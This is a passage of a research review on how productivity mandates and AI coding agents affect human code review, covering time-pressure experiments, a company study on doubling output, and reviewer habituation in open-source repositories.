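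The extra time is weak evidence of extra care. It is one of six comparisons, and a standard correction for multiple comparisons would require a *p*-value below about 0.008. The paper also includes a stray paragraph about a different design, in which participants fixed bugs with a colleague or an AI assistant, which is a reason for some caution about its details. More importantly, the "high priority" label didn't reduce the time reviewers had, and they may take it to mean only that the change matters. The experiment suggests that a manager can call a change urgent without getting a worse review if reviewers still have time to read it.

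### Taking an AI system's advice against the clock

Reviewing an agent's code is a bit like taking advice, since the agent proposes something and a person decides whether to accept it. Several experiments have tested whether people accept more bad advice when they are short of time.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked people online to choose medicines for imaginary aliens by following a set of logical rules. An AI system recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time and a second-best or wrong one otherwise. Participants under pressure saw a timer count down from 60 seconds for each patient, although they could still answer after it ran out. The researchers measured over-reliance, meaning how often people gave the AI's answer when it was not the best one. In an experiment with 316 participants,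 over-reliance rose from 41% to 59% under the timer when the recommendation appeared with the question, but only from 36% to 44% when people had to give their own answer first.

Accuracy fell only slightly for those who saw the recommendation first, from 0.77 to 0.74 on a scale that gives one point for the best medicine and half a point for the second best. But they took 41 seconds per patient instead of 76. Over a 20-minute session, they would treat about 29 patients instead of 16 and lose about eight points to poor choices instead of four. Similarly, if engineers merge nearly twice as many code changes and check each one only slightly less well, the number of faults could double while the fault rate barely changes.

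The timer reduced accuracy more among people who had no AI help, from 0.66 to 0.51, so relying on the AI was partly a sensible response to having less time. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) similarly found that people who had a language model from the start wrote better essays when time was short, but tended to write worse ones when they had enough time.

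An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, with 159 participants, found no significant rise in over-reliance under time pressure (from 51% to 56%). The same people worked in five-minute blocks with and without timers, and those who had worked with a timer kept up the faster pace after it was removed, which may have hidden its effect. A rushed month may also change how a team works afterwards, though five-minute blocks are weak evidence for that.

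The results for trained professionals are more mixed. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 pathology staff to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI system's estimate. Half the images came with a ten-second countdown. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its estimate, the average rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under the countdown. But bad advice overturned a correct judgement equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 assessments in each condition. Those mistakes were larger under the countdown, about 28 percentage points off the true figure instead of 19, but there were too few of them to be sure of the difference. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) later reanalysed the same data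 in *Stuck on Suggestions* and found that participants gave the AI's estimate more weight under time pressure, but still slightly less than their own.

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, compared a time limit with a financial penalty. They asked 302 online workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones and paid a 50-cent bonus for each correct answer. In one condition, workers had to answer within 30 seconds to earn the bonus, and in another they lost 80 cents for each mistake. The time limit made workers worse at accepting good advice and at rejecting bad advice, but the effect was clear only among those who also saw an explanation written by ChatGPT. These workers also rushed more than they had to, taking about 20 seconds per review under the limit and about 30 without it.

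The penalty did not reliably make people more careful, and some groups became worse at rejecting bad advice. In theory, an engineer who bears more of the loss from a fault should check more. However, losing 80 cents on a task that human judges get right only 55% of the time is very different from being held responsible for an outage.

In Hua, Hancock and Carragher's *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025), 129 people decided whether two photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after two, five or ten seconds, and a facial recognition system that was 92.3% accurate then showed its answer. The system improved people's accuracy most when they had the least time to look. When the system was wrong, their accuracy fell at every time limit. An earlier experiment by the same researchers showed a similar pattern that was not statistically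 significant, possibly because the task was too easy.

Other experiments had the opposite result. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study in which people relied on automation less when time was short, and Swaroop and colleagues cite one in which giving people less time to reconsider an answer usually reduced their reliance on the AI. This may be because weighing advice also takes time, so a person who has already formed a view may stick with it. Time pressure often makes people rely more on AI, but the effect depends on the task and on when the advice arrives.

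### Inspection under a running target

In the psychology study *Matching Faces Against the Clock* (2016), Bindemann, Fysh and colleagues had people compare pairs of faces while a display showed whether they were on track to meet a time target. The display was more like a throughput dashboard than a countdown on a single decision. Accuracy fell as the target tightened from ten seconds per pair to two, but the point where it began to fall varied between eight and two seconds.

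Fysh and Bindemann (2017), in *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, used a similar display and made mismatched faces rare, much as serious faults are rare in code. Accuracy fell once the target time was down to four seconds. According to Hua and colleagues, people typically take five or six seconds when nobody hurries them. So it seems that a moderate target can have little effect on accuracy, while one that forces people to work faster than their natural pace reduces it.

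Fysh and Bindemann also found that people became more inclined to answer "match" as the session went on, regardless of the time pressure. A code reviewer could show a similar drift, approving more changes as the week goes by. Without a comparison group working at its own pace, a researcher could easily blame the productivity target for an effect of habituation.

### Why a one-hour deadline differs from a year-long target

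Software has short deadlines too, such as those at hackathons, where checking appears to be among the steps most likely to be dropped, according to *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026). A productivity mandate, by contrast, usually leaves engineers free to decide which tasks to take on, how to do them and how many evenings to work. Someone with one hour to build a recipe finder has few ways to save time, whereas a team with a year can automate its tests, hire a reviewer or argue that the target is unrealistic. At the company that He and colleagues studied, engineers took ten months to reach the target of doubling their merged pull requests. A one-hour experiment would miss whatever they learned during those months.

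Over a year, shortcuts that seem harmless can also become routine, as Rasmussen's theory of drift predicts, and reviewers can tire. A laboratory deadline could therefore overstate a mandate's effect, because participants have no time to adapt, or understate it, because bad habits have no time to form.

Time pressure also takes a different form at work than in experiments. Rosbach and colleagues point out that deadlines in real pathology work apply to a volume of specimens rather than to each one. Code review is similar. A reviewer with 30 pull requests waiting can spend an hour on each risky one and a minute on each trivial one, which a fixed limit per decision does not allow, but she may also read none of them properly.

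The stakes also differ between experiments and engineering work. A participant in an experiment risks a small bonus and never sees the consequences of a mistake. An engineer may fear for her job if she misses a target, which gives her a stronger reason to hurry than any laboratory timer. But she may also have to repair the system at night if she ships a fault, which gives her a stronger reason to be careful than the participant has. The multitask model explains why the balance between these pressures depends on what the company measures and rewards, which a laboratory countdown cannot reproduce.

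### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomly assigns output targets to software teams and counts the security faults in what they ship. In the closest studies, Padmakumar and colleagues varied the time limit but did not count security faults, and other researchers counted faults but did not vary the pressure.

In one of these, *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers wrote security-related code with and without GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. None produced a fully secure program either way. They knew the researchers would evaluate security, yet few explicitly considered it when working with Copilot. Another, *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), checked developers' programs for five common weaknesses, including ones that let an attacker send commands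 to a database. It compared developers by experience and by whether they used free or paid AI tools.

The Copilot result matters for the design of the missing experiment. If nobody writes fully secure code even without a target, grading code as pass or fail would show no difference between the groups, so the researchers would have to count faults and weight them by severity. They would also need to report faults both per change and in total, since the total can rise while the rate stays flat. Auditors should not know which teams had a target.

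The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose that 20% of changes contain a serious security fault without a target and 30% with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

7.84 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290 changes.

A large company could merge that many changes in a few days, but the formula treats every change as independent. Changes from the same team share authors, reviewers and habits, so the number of teams matters more than the number of changes. Twenty engineers in each group would not be enough if they all came from one or two teams.

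A third group with the same target and enough extra reviewers to keep each reviewer's load steady would help show whether any rise in faults came from overload or cutting corners.

Few companies would impose a target just to test whether it does harm, but one that already plans to introduce a target could randomly choose which teams start first and compare them with the teams still waiting. Developers at the company that He and colleagues studied instead chose when to adopt AI and how heavily to use it, so those who changed most may have differed from the rest from the start.

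## A company that set out to double its engineers' output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed the research and development staff a goal of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company gave He and colleagues access to its internal records, so they could follow output and code review month by month, before and after the announcement. The target applied to everyone at once, so this isn't the missing experiment, but it covers ten months of ordinary work under a real mandate, which no laboratory study does.

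The data run from January 2024 to April 2026 and cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. Logs from two coding tools, Cursor and Claude Code, show who used AI each month and how heavily. The anonymous company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. It was an unusually favourable place to introduce AI. It set no limit on usage, and its spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per active developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. He and colleagues therefore treat the effects they found as an upper bound rather than as typical of the industry.

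### Separating AI's effect from other changes

A before-and-after comparison would mix the effect of AI with the effects of everything else that changed at the company in those two years. Comparing AI users with non-users would also be misleading, because the early adopters produced far more pull requests than their colleagues before they had the tools.

The researchers used a staggered difference-in-differences design instead. It compares each developer's output before and after adopting AI, then removes the change seen over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Suppose Ana starts using AI in March and goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26, a rise of 30%. Ben doesn't use AI yet and goes from 10 to 11, a rise of 10%. If Ana's output would also have risen 10% without AI, then AI multiplied it by 1.3/1.1, a gain of about 18%. The design is "staggered" because developers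 adopt AI at different times. When Ben starts in August, the calculation also includes his output before and after adoption.

The main equation does this for all developers together:

log(*y*ᵢₜ) = αᵢ + β₁ Adoptedᵢₜ + β₂ Postₜ + εᵢₜ

- *y*ᵢₜ is the number of pull requests that developer *i* opened in month *t*.
- αᵢ is a constant for each developer, which absorbs lasting differences such as skill or seniority.
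- Adoptedᵢₜ is 1 in months when the logs show the developer using an AI tool, and 0 otherwise.
- Postₜ is 1 in the months after the mandate, and 0 before it.
- εᵢₜ is whatever the equation leaves unexplained.

Because output is in logarithms, a β₁ of 0.354 means that adopting AI multiplies output by *e*^0.354, or about 1.42. This is only AI's effect if developers were not already speeding up when they adopted it. Their output was flat in the months before adoption and rose only afterwards, which rules out a steady rise that began earlier. However, the increase could still reflect developers starting big coding projects in the same month they adopted AI.

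In their preferred version, the researchers replace Postₜ with a separate constant for each calendar month. These constants absorb anything that affected the whole company in a given month, such as a holiday or a reorganisation, which makes the estimate of AI's effect more cautious. But the mandate also affected the whole company, so the constants absorb its direct effect too.

### Output doubled, but slowly

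Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month from January to April 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The company's own measure, which counts merged pull requests and includes engineers in months when they produced nothing, increased by a factor of 2.31. By both measures, the company met its target about two months early.

How much of this came from AI depends on the method:

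| Method | β₁ | Gain from adopting AI |
|---|---|---|
| Main equation | 0.354 | 42% |
| Main equation without the developers who never adopted AI | 0.369 | 45% |
| Separate constant for each calendar month | 0.201 | 22% |
| Callaway–Sant'Anna method | 0.162 (not significant) | 18% |
| Borusyak imputation method | 0.132 (*p* < 0.10) | 14% |

The last two methods never use people who have already adopted AI as the comparison group. The main equation does, a known flaw that can distort its estimates if early adopters keep improving. He and colleagues argue that the last two methods understate AI's effect because output rose steeply across the company in early 2026, even among people who had not yet adopted the tools, and the methods count that rise as a change over time rather than an effect of AI.

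A single figure for adoption also can't show growth over time, so the researchers added a term for the number of AI-written lines a developer had accumulated by the previous month. In the preferred version, output rises by about 12% when a developer adopts AI, and each doubling of accumulated lines goes with roughly another 1.7%. At the usage developers had reached by April 2026, the two effects together imply output 1.46 times its level without AI. The estimate for accumulated lines is less certain, because developers who ship more code also accumulate more AI-written lines. High output may therefore lead to heavy AI use as well as result from it.

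The change at the mandate date was small. In the main equation, β₂ is 0.093, or about 10% more pull requests. When the model accounts for accumulated use, the estimate falls slightly below zero and is not statistically significant.

The mandate may have mattered more than the small β₂ suggests, because most developers began using Claude Code in a wave that followed it. If the email led Ana to try the tool in July and the tool raised her output, that gain is counted under adoption, and only the remainder is counted under the mandate. The small β₂ shows that the announcement did not make people much faster immediately, but it is little evidence of what effect the target had over the next ten months.

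### Whether the extra output was real

The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Engineers are therefore unlikely to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target for pull requests. The extra lines don't prove that they got more done, though, because AI tools may simply write longer code.

Engineers didn't reach the target mainly by choosing easy tasks, either. The researchers sorted pull requests by their titles and branch names and estimated how much each type had grown for a given developer at April 2026 levels of AI use. New features grew 2.1 times and bug fixes 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. A third of the pull requests fitted no category, and AI tools tend to write clearer titles, which make pull requests easier to sort, so the growth in individual categories may be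 overstated. Maintenance work grew 1.9 times, but the category combines tests with documentation, clean-up and routine updates, so its growth doesn't show whether engineers wrote enough tests for all the new code.

Developers worked somewhat more. The average developer was active on 15 days a month, up from 14, and activity outside usual hours rose from 7% to 11% of the total. Weekend work doubled, but only from about 0.3 days a month to 0.6. The extra days explain at most a fifth of the increase in output.

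### What happened to code review

Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times the early-2025 baseline because output per developer doubled and the number of active developers grew by a factor of about 1.5. The pool of reviewers also grew by a factor of 1.5, enough to keep up if output per developer had stayed the same. Instead, the load on each reviewer doubled, and the typical change was longer too.

Over the same period, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a substantive review fell from about 39% to 21%, while silent approvals stayed at about half. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

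Falling shares of a growing total can be misleading, so it helps to convert them into counts. For every 1,000 pull requests at the start, there were 3,100 at the end:

| Human review | Share at start | Share at end | Count at start | Count at end | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantive | 39% | 21% | 390 | 651 | 1.7 times |
| Silent approval only | 50% | 47% | 500 | 1,457 | 2.9 times |
| None | 11% | 32% | 110 | 992 | 9 times |
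| Total | 100% | 100% | 1,000 | 3,100 | 3.1 times |

These counts are approximate because the growth in volume is measured from January to April 2025, but He and colleagues do not say which months the starting shares of review cover. Substantive review peaked at about 48% of merged pull requests before the mandate, according to their supplement. Using that peak as the starting share, the number of substantively reviewed changes grew only 1.4 times. If people had reviewed 85% of changes in early 2025 instead of 89%, the number of unreviewed changes would have grown 6.6 times instead of nine. With any of these starting shares, people commented on more changes than before, and far more changes went in without any person reviewing them.

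Judging by their comments, reviewers did about as much careful work as before and approved the additional changes without writing anything. The number of substantively reviewed changes grew 1.7 times and the number of reviewers 1.5 times, so the average reviewer commented on slightly more changes than before. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled.

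To keep the share of changes that got substantive review at its old level, each reviewer would have had to comment on about twice as many changes, or six a month instead of three for the median reviewer. That doesn't sound impossible, which counts a little against the idea that reviewers simply ran out of time. But a few people do a large part of the reviewing, and the median doesn't reflect how busy they were.

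Changes that did get a substantive review also took longer to merge. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of these changes took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Across all pull requests, the backlog cleared and waiting times fell again in early 2026 because a growing share bypassed careful human review.

### Automation and auto-approval

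Automated review overtook human review within months of the mandate. A change that fast must have come mainly from a company-wide decision to turn on the tools, since individual engineers growing careless would not have caused it.

People also reviewed many of the pull requests that AI systems reviewed. If people reviewed 68% of pull requests and AI systems reviewed 84%, at least 52% had both kinds of review. AI systems must also have reviewed at least half of the changes that no person reviewed, which leaves at most 16% of all changes with no review. Before the mandate, at most 11% had no review. Because these are only upper limits, the published shares don't show whether more changes went in without any review.

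Late in the study, the company also began to let an AI system approve some changes, which could then merge without a person's approval. He and colleagues don't say how many changes took this route. Part of the fall in human review therefore came from a policy that managers chose, so not every change merged without human review was a case of an engineer skipping a step.

AI-authored code did not get less human review than comparable code. The company labels pull requests that it attributes to AI, and the labelled share rose from almost nothing to about 90%. The researchers compared labelled and unlabelled pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the mandate, labelled pull requests were 0.2 percentage points less likely to get a human review, a difference that was not statistically significant. They also received about 9% more human comments and took about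 20% longer to go from first human review to merge.

Human review became less common for both AI's code and colleagues' own code, so reviewers do not seem to have relaxed their checks only for AI's code. By the end, though, few unlabelled changes remained to compare with. The comparison also can't explain why review declined overall, because it removes the effect of anything that influenced all changes in the same month.

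The answer can change when the pull requests being compared come from different authors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in open-source AI projects, the human review rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-assisted pull requests than for others. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so it seems to reflect who uses AI heavily rather than how reviewers treat AI-assisted code.

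### Whether more faults got through

If thinner review let more faults through, engineers should have had to undo or repair more changes. The company's overall revert rate stayed flat or fell slightly. With three times as many changes, a flat rate still means more reverts in total, but it suggests that the typical change did not get much worse.

He and colleagues also checked whether the author of a merged change opened a bug fix in the same repository within seven days. This happened 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-labelled changes. But busy authors open more pull requests of every kind, so the researchers ran the same test on new features, which a faulty change should not make more common. New features were also more common, by 4.8 points. The estimated difference between the two effects was 0.3 points, well within what chance could produce (*p* = 0.78), and the result over 14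 days was similar.

This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it can't detect small changes in the number of serious faults. For about 45% of all merged changes, the engineer who wrote the change opened a bug fix within a week, mostly for reasons that may have had nothing to do with that change. The researchers did not know which files each fix touched, and they did not count fixes by other engineers.

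Security faults are especially easy to miss with measures like these. Suppose a change to the refund page calculates every amount correctly but lets customers see other people's bank details by altering the web address. The page works, so nobody complains and nobody reverts the change. An attacker or an auditor might find the fault a year later, and a security team might then fix it in a different repository. The share of AI-authored changes rose fastest after November 2025, so hidden faults in most of them had only a few months to surface before the study ended.

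The revert rate also barely changes when rare faults become more common. If serious security faults rose from one in 1,000 changes to two in 1,000 while the number of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, the company would have 6.2 times as many of these faults. Even if engineers found and reverted every one, the revert rate would rise by only 0.1 percentage points.

The study has no data on outages, leaks or security scans, but Honeycomb, which sells tools for monitoring software, has published its incident counts. In August 2025 its founders asked all employees to aim to double their productivity within a year. According to Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day*, changes merged on its busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to 74. Incidents rose from about 18.5 per quarter in 2024 to 32 in the first quarter of 2026 and 53 in the second, which is 2.9 times the 2024 rate.

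Honeycomb attributes the rise in incidents mainly to volume, because it made far more changes at a similar fault rate. It reports no catastrophic failure caused by AI, and credits safeguards such as restricted access and feature flags, which let engineers switch off a new function without removing its code. Honeycomb also changed its strategy and hired engineers during the same period, and says it can't isolate any one cause. Its figures still show how incidents facing customers and on-call engineers can nearly triple without anyone dropping a check.

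### Target or volume?

He and colleagues estimate how adopting AI changed output. Their design could not estimate how the mandate changed review, because the target covered everyone from the same day, whether or not they used AI. The researchers subtract the change among non-adopters from the change among adopters, which cancels out any pressure that both groups felt. The figures on falling human review are company-wide totals with no comparison group.

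When individual developers were tracked, both their reviews with comments and their approvals without comments increased after they adopted AI, but the approvals without comments increased faster. This is stronger evidence than the company totals that lighter reviewing is linked to AI adoption. Pressure from the productivity target is only one possible explanation. A developer who has just adopted AI may want to get back to her own pull requests because the company counts them, but she may also have more colleagues' changes waiting or trust AI-written code more.

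Looking for a sudden change in output at the mandate date would not solve the problem either. The researchers tested this kind of comparison using a fake release date in August 2025, when no important AI model came out. They found an effect about as large as at the real release dates. Output was changing so much from month to month that almost any date could appear to matter. The same caution applies to June 2025, when the company was also rolling out Claude Code.

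Some of the evidence fits overload better than corner-cutting. Load per reviewer doubled, reviewers completed as many reviews with comments as before, and AI-authored changes fared no worse than others. We would expect this pattern if reviewers had a fixed amount of time for careful reading, but it could also arise if they could have made more time and spent it on their own output instead.

Pressure may also have contributed to the steep rise in early 2026. Average output per developer roughly doubled, but in the preferred model, each person's own use of AI accounts for a gain of only about 1.5 times. Something else raised output across the company, including among people who had not adopted the tools. An approaching deadline could have had that effect, as could unlogged AI use. Of the 113 developers who never adopted AI according to the logs, 36 had written at least one pull request with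 the AI label.

The target also helped cause the overload, because it set off the adoption that raised output. Managers can respond to overload by automating review, as Intercom, the software company behind the AI agent Fin, has done. In Fin's *2×*, Intercom's technology chief describes the company's own drive to double merged pull requests per head. He writes that higher expectations for throughput put "pressure on the whole system" and expose bottlenecks, which the company then removes. One of these bottlenecks was human approval. Within a few weeks of introducing AI approval, 19.2% of merged changes went through with no human reviewer, and the company wanted to pass 50%. It began with low-risk changes, and 86% of the changes the AI approved were 20 lines or shorter.

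Here the loss of a human check is explicitly linked to the target, but it was a deliberate decision by management, not a hurried engineer's lapse. The post reports that downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35% over 11 months while deployments doubled. If that is right, the change may have done the company little harm, although downtime wouldn't reveal a data leak that caused no outage. The post is a company's account of its own success. It also can't count as an independent replication of the study by He and colleagues, because they don't name the company they studied and it could be this one.

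In their supplement, He and colleagues report many further checks on output, covering whether engineers split their work, how long they worked, and whether the logs date adoption correctly. None of these checks compares reviewers who had the same load but faced different pressure. For future work, they suggest comparing the company with similar firms that adopted AI without an official throughput target, mainly to find out how much of the measured gain is real. The same comparison would help explain the fall in human review. If review fell just as far at firms where volume doubled without a target, the extra code would be enough to explain the fall. If it held up better there, pressure from the target would be a more likely cause, provided the firms had hired reviewers at similar rates and used automated approval to a similar extent.

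## Review of agents' code in public repositories

Open-source projects publish their code and a record of who proposed and reviewed each change and what they wrote. Many reviewers are volunteers with no manager or output target. If they too check agents' code less carefully over time, something other than a productivity mandate can cause this, such as habituation, a growing queue of pull requests or justified trust in the tools.

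The comparison is imperfect because companies pay many open-source contributors, and some companies develop their own products in public. None of the studies below separates employees from volunteers. In one of them, 52 people each submitted at least 50 reviews of agent-written pull requests within seven months, which suggests that reviewing was part of their jobs.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) notes that open-source volunteers can easily abandon a tool that frustrates them, whereas a company's mandate may keep people using it. But companies may catch more problems because they can require review and testing. A decline in scrutiny among volunteers would therefore show that scrutiny can decline without a mandate, but pressure could still make the decline faster or steeper in companies.

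### Four hundred repeat reviewers

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for habituation in AIDev, a dataset of pull requests that coding agents submitted to public repositories on GitHub. They selected 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests between January and July 2025, and compared each person's earlier reviews with their later ones. The 400 reviewers wrote 11,429 reviews, with a median of 17 each. A review can approve a change, request corrections or only comment, so approval rates are well below 100% even for good code.

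| Measure | Earlier reviews | Later reviews | What the columns compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 30.1% | 36.8% | First and second half |
| Median wait for a review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours | First and second half |
| Reviews that requested corrections | 11.2% | 5.6% | First and last tenth |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 | First and last tenth |
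| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 | First and last tenth |

The rise in approvals is modest but too consistent to be chance. About 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest did not change. The fall in requests for corrections is less certain, because the paper gives the same two figures for the halves as for the tenths, while its breakdown by tenths implies a smaller fall between the halves, from about 9% to 7%.

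The longer wait is hard to interpret because it runs from the opening of a pull request to its review, including time in a queue, and nobody measured how long reviewers spent reading. A careless reviewer can leave a change untouched for 13 hours and then approve it in ten seconds. Yu and colleagues think a growing backlog is a likely reason for the longer wait. If they are right, workload was also rising in these projects, which makes it harder to attribute the change in approvals to habituation alone.

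They still favour habituation over justified trust, because the reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less (a correlation of −0.556). They argue that a reviewer who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect the code as closely as before. But the number of comments depends on how much a reviewer finds to object to, as well as on how closely they read. If an agent starts writing better code, a reviewer who reads every line will find less to object to, so they will approve more and comment less.

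Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality over time, so they cannot rule out that reviewers became more approving because the agents improved. They call this a crucial limitation, since all four agents they compared received updates during 2025. They did check that the agents' pull requests were not getting smaller. They also found that people who reviewed more than one agent became more approving of Copilot, Devin and Codex by about nine percentage points each. This makes it less likely that one agent's improvement explains the result, but several could have improved at once.

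### The comparison with human-written code

If reviewers were becoming more lenient in general, they should also have approved more human-written code. To test this, Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same repositories. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' code 30.7% of the time and human-written code 37.8% of the time. By June, the rate for human-written code had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the rate for agents' code, which had reached 41.7% by July.

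So general leniency does not explain the rise in approvals of agents' code. But the comparison is between groups of reviews, not individual reviewers over time, because only 26 people had reviewed enough agent-written code in both periods to track individually. Developers may also have given agents more of the easy tasks and kept the hard ones, which would raise approvals for agents and lower them for people even if every reviewer kept the same standards.

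Yu and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from the effect of time. They fitted a model for each reviewer and found that approvals rose with the number of reviews the person had done and hardly at all with the date. However, each person's review count also rises over time, and most people did too few reviews for a model to reliably separate the two effects.

### The predictions that failed

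In a September 2026 follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang tested whether habituation shows in the wording of comments. They analyzed 10,104 comments that the same 400 reviewers had made on specific lines of code. They expected comments to become more repetitive, less informative, less specific to the code and less likely to ask for something concrete. They also expected these changes to appear before approvals rose, which would have given teams an early warning.

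Neither prediction held. None of the four measures of wording declined, and a model that used them to tell a reviewer's early comments from later ones did worse than a model that always gave the same answer. Changes in approval rates mostly came before changes in how specific the comments were, the reverse of the predicted order.

Comments also stayed the same length, at about 17.5 words. Together with the earlier figures, this means that reviewers wrote fewer comments but not worse ones. They may have given some changes close attention and others almost none, or they may have found fewer faults.

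The follow-up did find a change using sentence embeddings, which turn each comment into a list of numbers so that comments with similar meanings are close together. The researchers averaged the embeddings of each person's early comments and late comments, and the distance between the two averages was 0.444, compared with 0.330 when they shuffled the same person's comments at random. People's comments changed over time, but in different directions for different people. A reviewer who moved from the payment code to the help pages would show a change like this without becoming any less careful.

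Yu and colleagues suggest that teams could use these distances to monitor habituation, but their results give little support for this. Their best model predicted whether a set of five comments came from the later half of a reviewer's comments, though later comments are not necessarily careless. The model scored 0.74 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, compared with 0.71 for always answering "later".

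The follow-up also reports no clear trend in approvals of human-written code over the same months, whereas the first paper reports a decline. Either result is evidence against reviewers becoming more lenient toward all code, but the contrast with agents' code is less striking if approvals of human-written code stayed level.

### More agent-written changes get a human review

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* collects practitioners' opinions on review and also analyzes pull requests in 2,860 public repositories. In those repositories, however, human review of agent-written changes became more common. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent-written changes had no human review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the steady rate of about 14% for human-written changes.

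A minority of projects accounted for much of the early figure. In May 2025, 34% of the repositories with agent-written changes merged all of them without review, and by February 2026 only 13% did. Projects also seem to have reviewed riskier changes more often. Over the whole period, projects that merged some changes without review skipped review for 69% of agents' changes to tests, but only 25% of agents' bug fixes. Reviewing selectively can be sensible, although a bad test can hide later faults.

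Projects also took longer to merge agents' changes, with the median time rising from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours in early 2026. The median for human-written changes also rose, from about five hours to eight, so the longer waits in *Habituation at the Gate* may have little to do with how people feel about agents.

But "human review" is a generous label here. The analysis counts a change as reviewed if any person took part in the review discussion, and that person may be the developer who told the agent to write the code. The researchers worked out who took part for each project's merged changes and averaged the results across projects:

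| People who took part in the review | Agent-written changes | Human-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The figure in the first row is higher than 12% and 14% because it covers the whole period and weights small and large projects equally.

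Agents' code gets either less or more independent review than people's code, depending on how one counts the second row. Suppose a developer asks an agent to change how an online shop calculates refunds, reads the result and merges it. If she is the author and the agent is her tool, nobody else has checked the code. Independent review then covers only the last two rows, which is 25.4% of agent-written changes and 48.0% of human-written ones. If the agent is the author, she is an independent reviewer, and the figure for agent-written changes rises to 65.5%, above the 48.0% for human-written ones.

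The name on a pull request can also affect the count. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), GitHub Copilot's agent opens the pull request itself after a maintainer assigns it a task. With other tools, the pull request may be under the developer's name.

Both ways of counting are valid, because review has more than one purpose. A developer who reviews her own agent's code may well catch a mistake, particularly since she knows what she asked for. But if she misunderstood how refunds should work, she will probably miss the same mistake in the code. And when she is the only reviewer, no colleague learns how the new code works. The fall in unreviewed changes seems to come mostly from more people reviewing their own agents' work, since the share that a second person reviewed grew much more slowly.

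### The choice of repositories matters too

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that 61% of the 33,596 agent-written pull requests in their sample received no review from either a person or an AI system. But in repositories that also had human-written pull requests in the sample, only 29% of agents' pull requests went unreviewed, compared with 35% of people's. The 61% figure therefore reflects which repositories agents work in more than how people treat agents' code.

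Much of the review in these projects was automated. A person took part in reviewing about 30% of agents' pull requests and 31% of human-written ones. In those reviews, around a quarter of people's comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with fewer than 2% on human-written code. Such an instruction shows that someone noticed a problem, but not that they read the rest of the change.

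Some evidence also suggests that people put more work into reviewing AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites Zhong and colleagues, who analyzed 278,790 review conversations and found that reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

### How the results fit together

The habituation studies and the repository analysis can both be right. The repository analysis measures whether anyone reviewed a change, while the habituation studies measure how often experienced reviewers approve the changes they review. A project could go from reviewing half of its agents' changes to reviewing nearly all of them, but less strictly.

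Wider review could even make reviewers look more lenient than they are. Suppose a reviewer approves 30% of risky changes and 60% of routine ones. At first she reads only risky changes, but later a quarter of what she reads is routine. Her approval rate rises from 30% to 37.5%, about the same increase as in *Habituation at the Gate*, even though her standards haven't changed. This probably can't explain the whole increase in that paper, because its data end in July 2025, before most of the growth in review happened.

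The trend in public projects also differs from the one at the company that set out to double its engineers' output, where the share of all changes with no human review rose from 11% to 32%. So human review does not have to shrink when engineers start using agents. Possible reasons for the difference include the company's productivity target, its decision to let an AI system approve some changes, and the doubling of its load per reviewer. The public studies don't measure reviewer load.

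### More code, more warnings

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* examines how a project's code changes after the project adopts an AI tool. He, Miller and colleagues found 806 public repositories that had begun using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, between January 2024 and March 2025. They compared these with 1,380 similar repositories that had not, using the same kind of before-and-after analysis as the company study.

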